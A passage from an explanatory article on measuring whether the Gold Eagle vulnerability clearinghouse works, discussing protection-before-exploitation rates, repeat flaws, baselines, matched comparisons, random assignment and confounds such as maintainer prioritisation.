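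**The share of operators protected before exploitation** is the closest measure of what the program is meant to achieve. It should include operators that used a mitigation because they couldn't install the patch. But the figure depends on knowing when attacks began. Suppose defenders first notice an attack on 1 June, when 70 of 100 operators have patched. If investigators later find that the attacks started on 10 May, when only 20 had patched, the share falls from 70% to 20%. A clearinghouse that detects attacks late would therefore appear to have protected more operators than it did. The figure may also be too high because operators that keep good records and agree to share them are probably quicker to patch than the rest.

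**Repeat flaws** can show that a patch was incomplete or that a vendor keeps making the same kind of mistake in new code. Counts of either kind can rise just because people search harder, or fall because nobody rechecks. To measure incomplete patches, the clearinghouse could retest a random sample of patches and publish the share that fail. A drop from 8 failures in 100 patches this year to 4 in 100 next year would be encouraging, though with samples that small it could be due to luck.

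### A baseline and a fair comparison

Moussouris wants the government to measure what share of flaws get fixed, how long patches take and how often bugs recur, before and after the program begins. Otherwise, she wrote for Luta Security, "nobody will know if it helped".

Officials could still reconstruct part of a baseline for the period before Gold Eagle started running in July. Old VINCE cases should show when reports arrived and when vendors responded, and open-source projects keep dated records of changes to their code. Finding out when operators installed patches would be harder, because many may not have kept the dates.

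Even a good baseline wouldn't be enough to show whether the clearinghouse works, because AI was changing both the number of reports and the speed of writing patches over the same period. If patches came out faster in 2027 than in early 2026, better coding models might be the reason. The more slowly the clearinghouse grew, the more likely that explanation would be.

Comparing flaws handled inside and outside Gold Eagle would help show whether it works, as long as the comparison also covers the period before the launch. In an invented example, projects that later joined took 60 days to patch a typical flaw before the launch, and similar projects that stayed out took 50. A year after the launch, both groups took 40 days. The participants improved by 20 days and the others by 10, so only about 10 days of the participants' improvement can be credited to Gold Eagle. Comparing the two groups only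 after the launch would have shown no benefit.

That estimate assumes the two groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. They might not have, because projects that join may have more staff, or may join because they are struggling. The flaws may differ too. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expects people to turn to Gold Eagle when a flaw needs national coordination, and those flaws would take longer to fix wherever people reported them. The comparison should at least match flaws by severity, number of vendors involved, and whether the report included a working proof of concept.

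A lottery would be more reliable. If Gold Eagle has room for only half of its low-risk findings, it could choose that half at random and send the rest straight to maintainers with no further help. The two groups would then be similar on average, apart from the clearinghouse's work. Withholding help at random would be unacceptable for a flaw that could shut down a hospital, but the clearinghouse can't handle every minor flaw anyway.

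Gold Eagle could also admit one industry at a time, perhaps starting with water utilities, and compare that industry's software with the software of industries still waiting to join. This would fit Moussouris's advice to build capacity deliberately and let officials fix early mistakes before they affected everyone. But industries differ more than randomly chosen flaws do, so the results would be less certain.

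All of these comparisons can go wrong when the same maintainer handles both groups of flaws. Suppose a maintainer can write ten patches a month and starts giving priority to Gold Eagle's reports. Those get fixed sooner and the others wait longer, so the clearinghouse looks effective even though the maintainer still writes only ten patches. Evaluators would also need to count all the patches each maintainer writes. If Gold Eagle's validation or its promised engineers helped, the maintainer could patch more than ten flaws a month, or at least choose ten that are more important.
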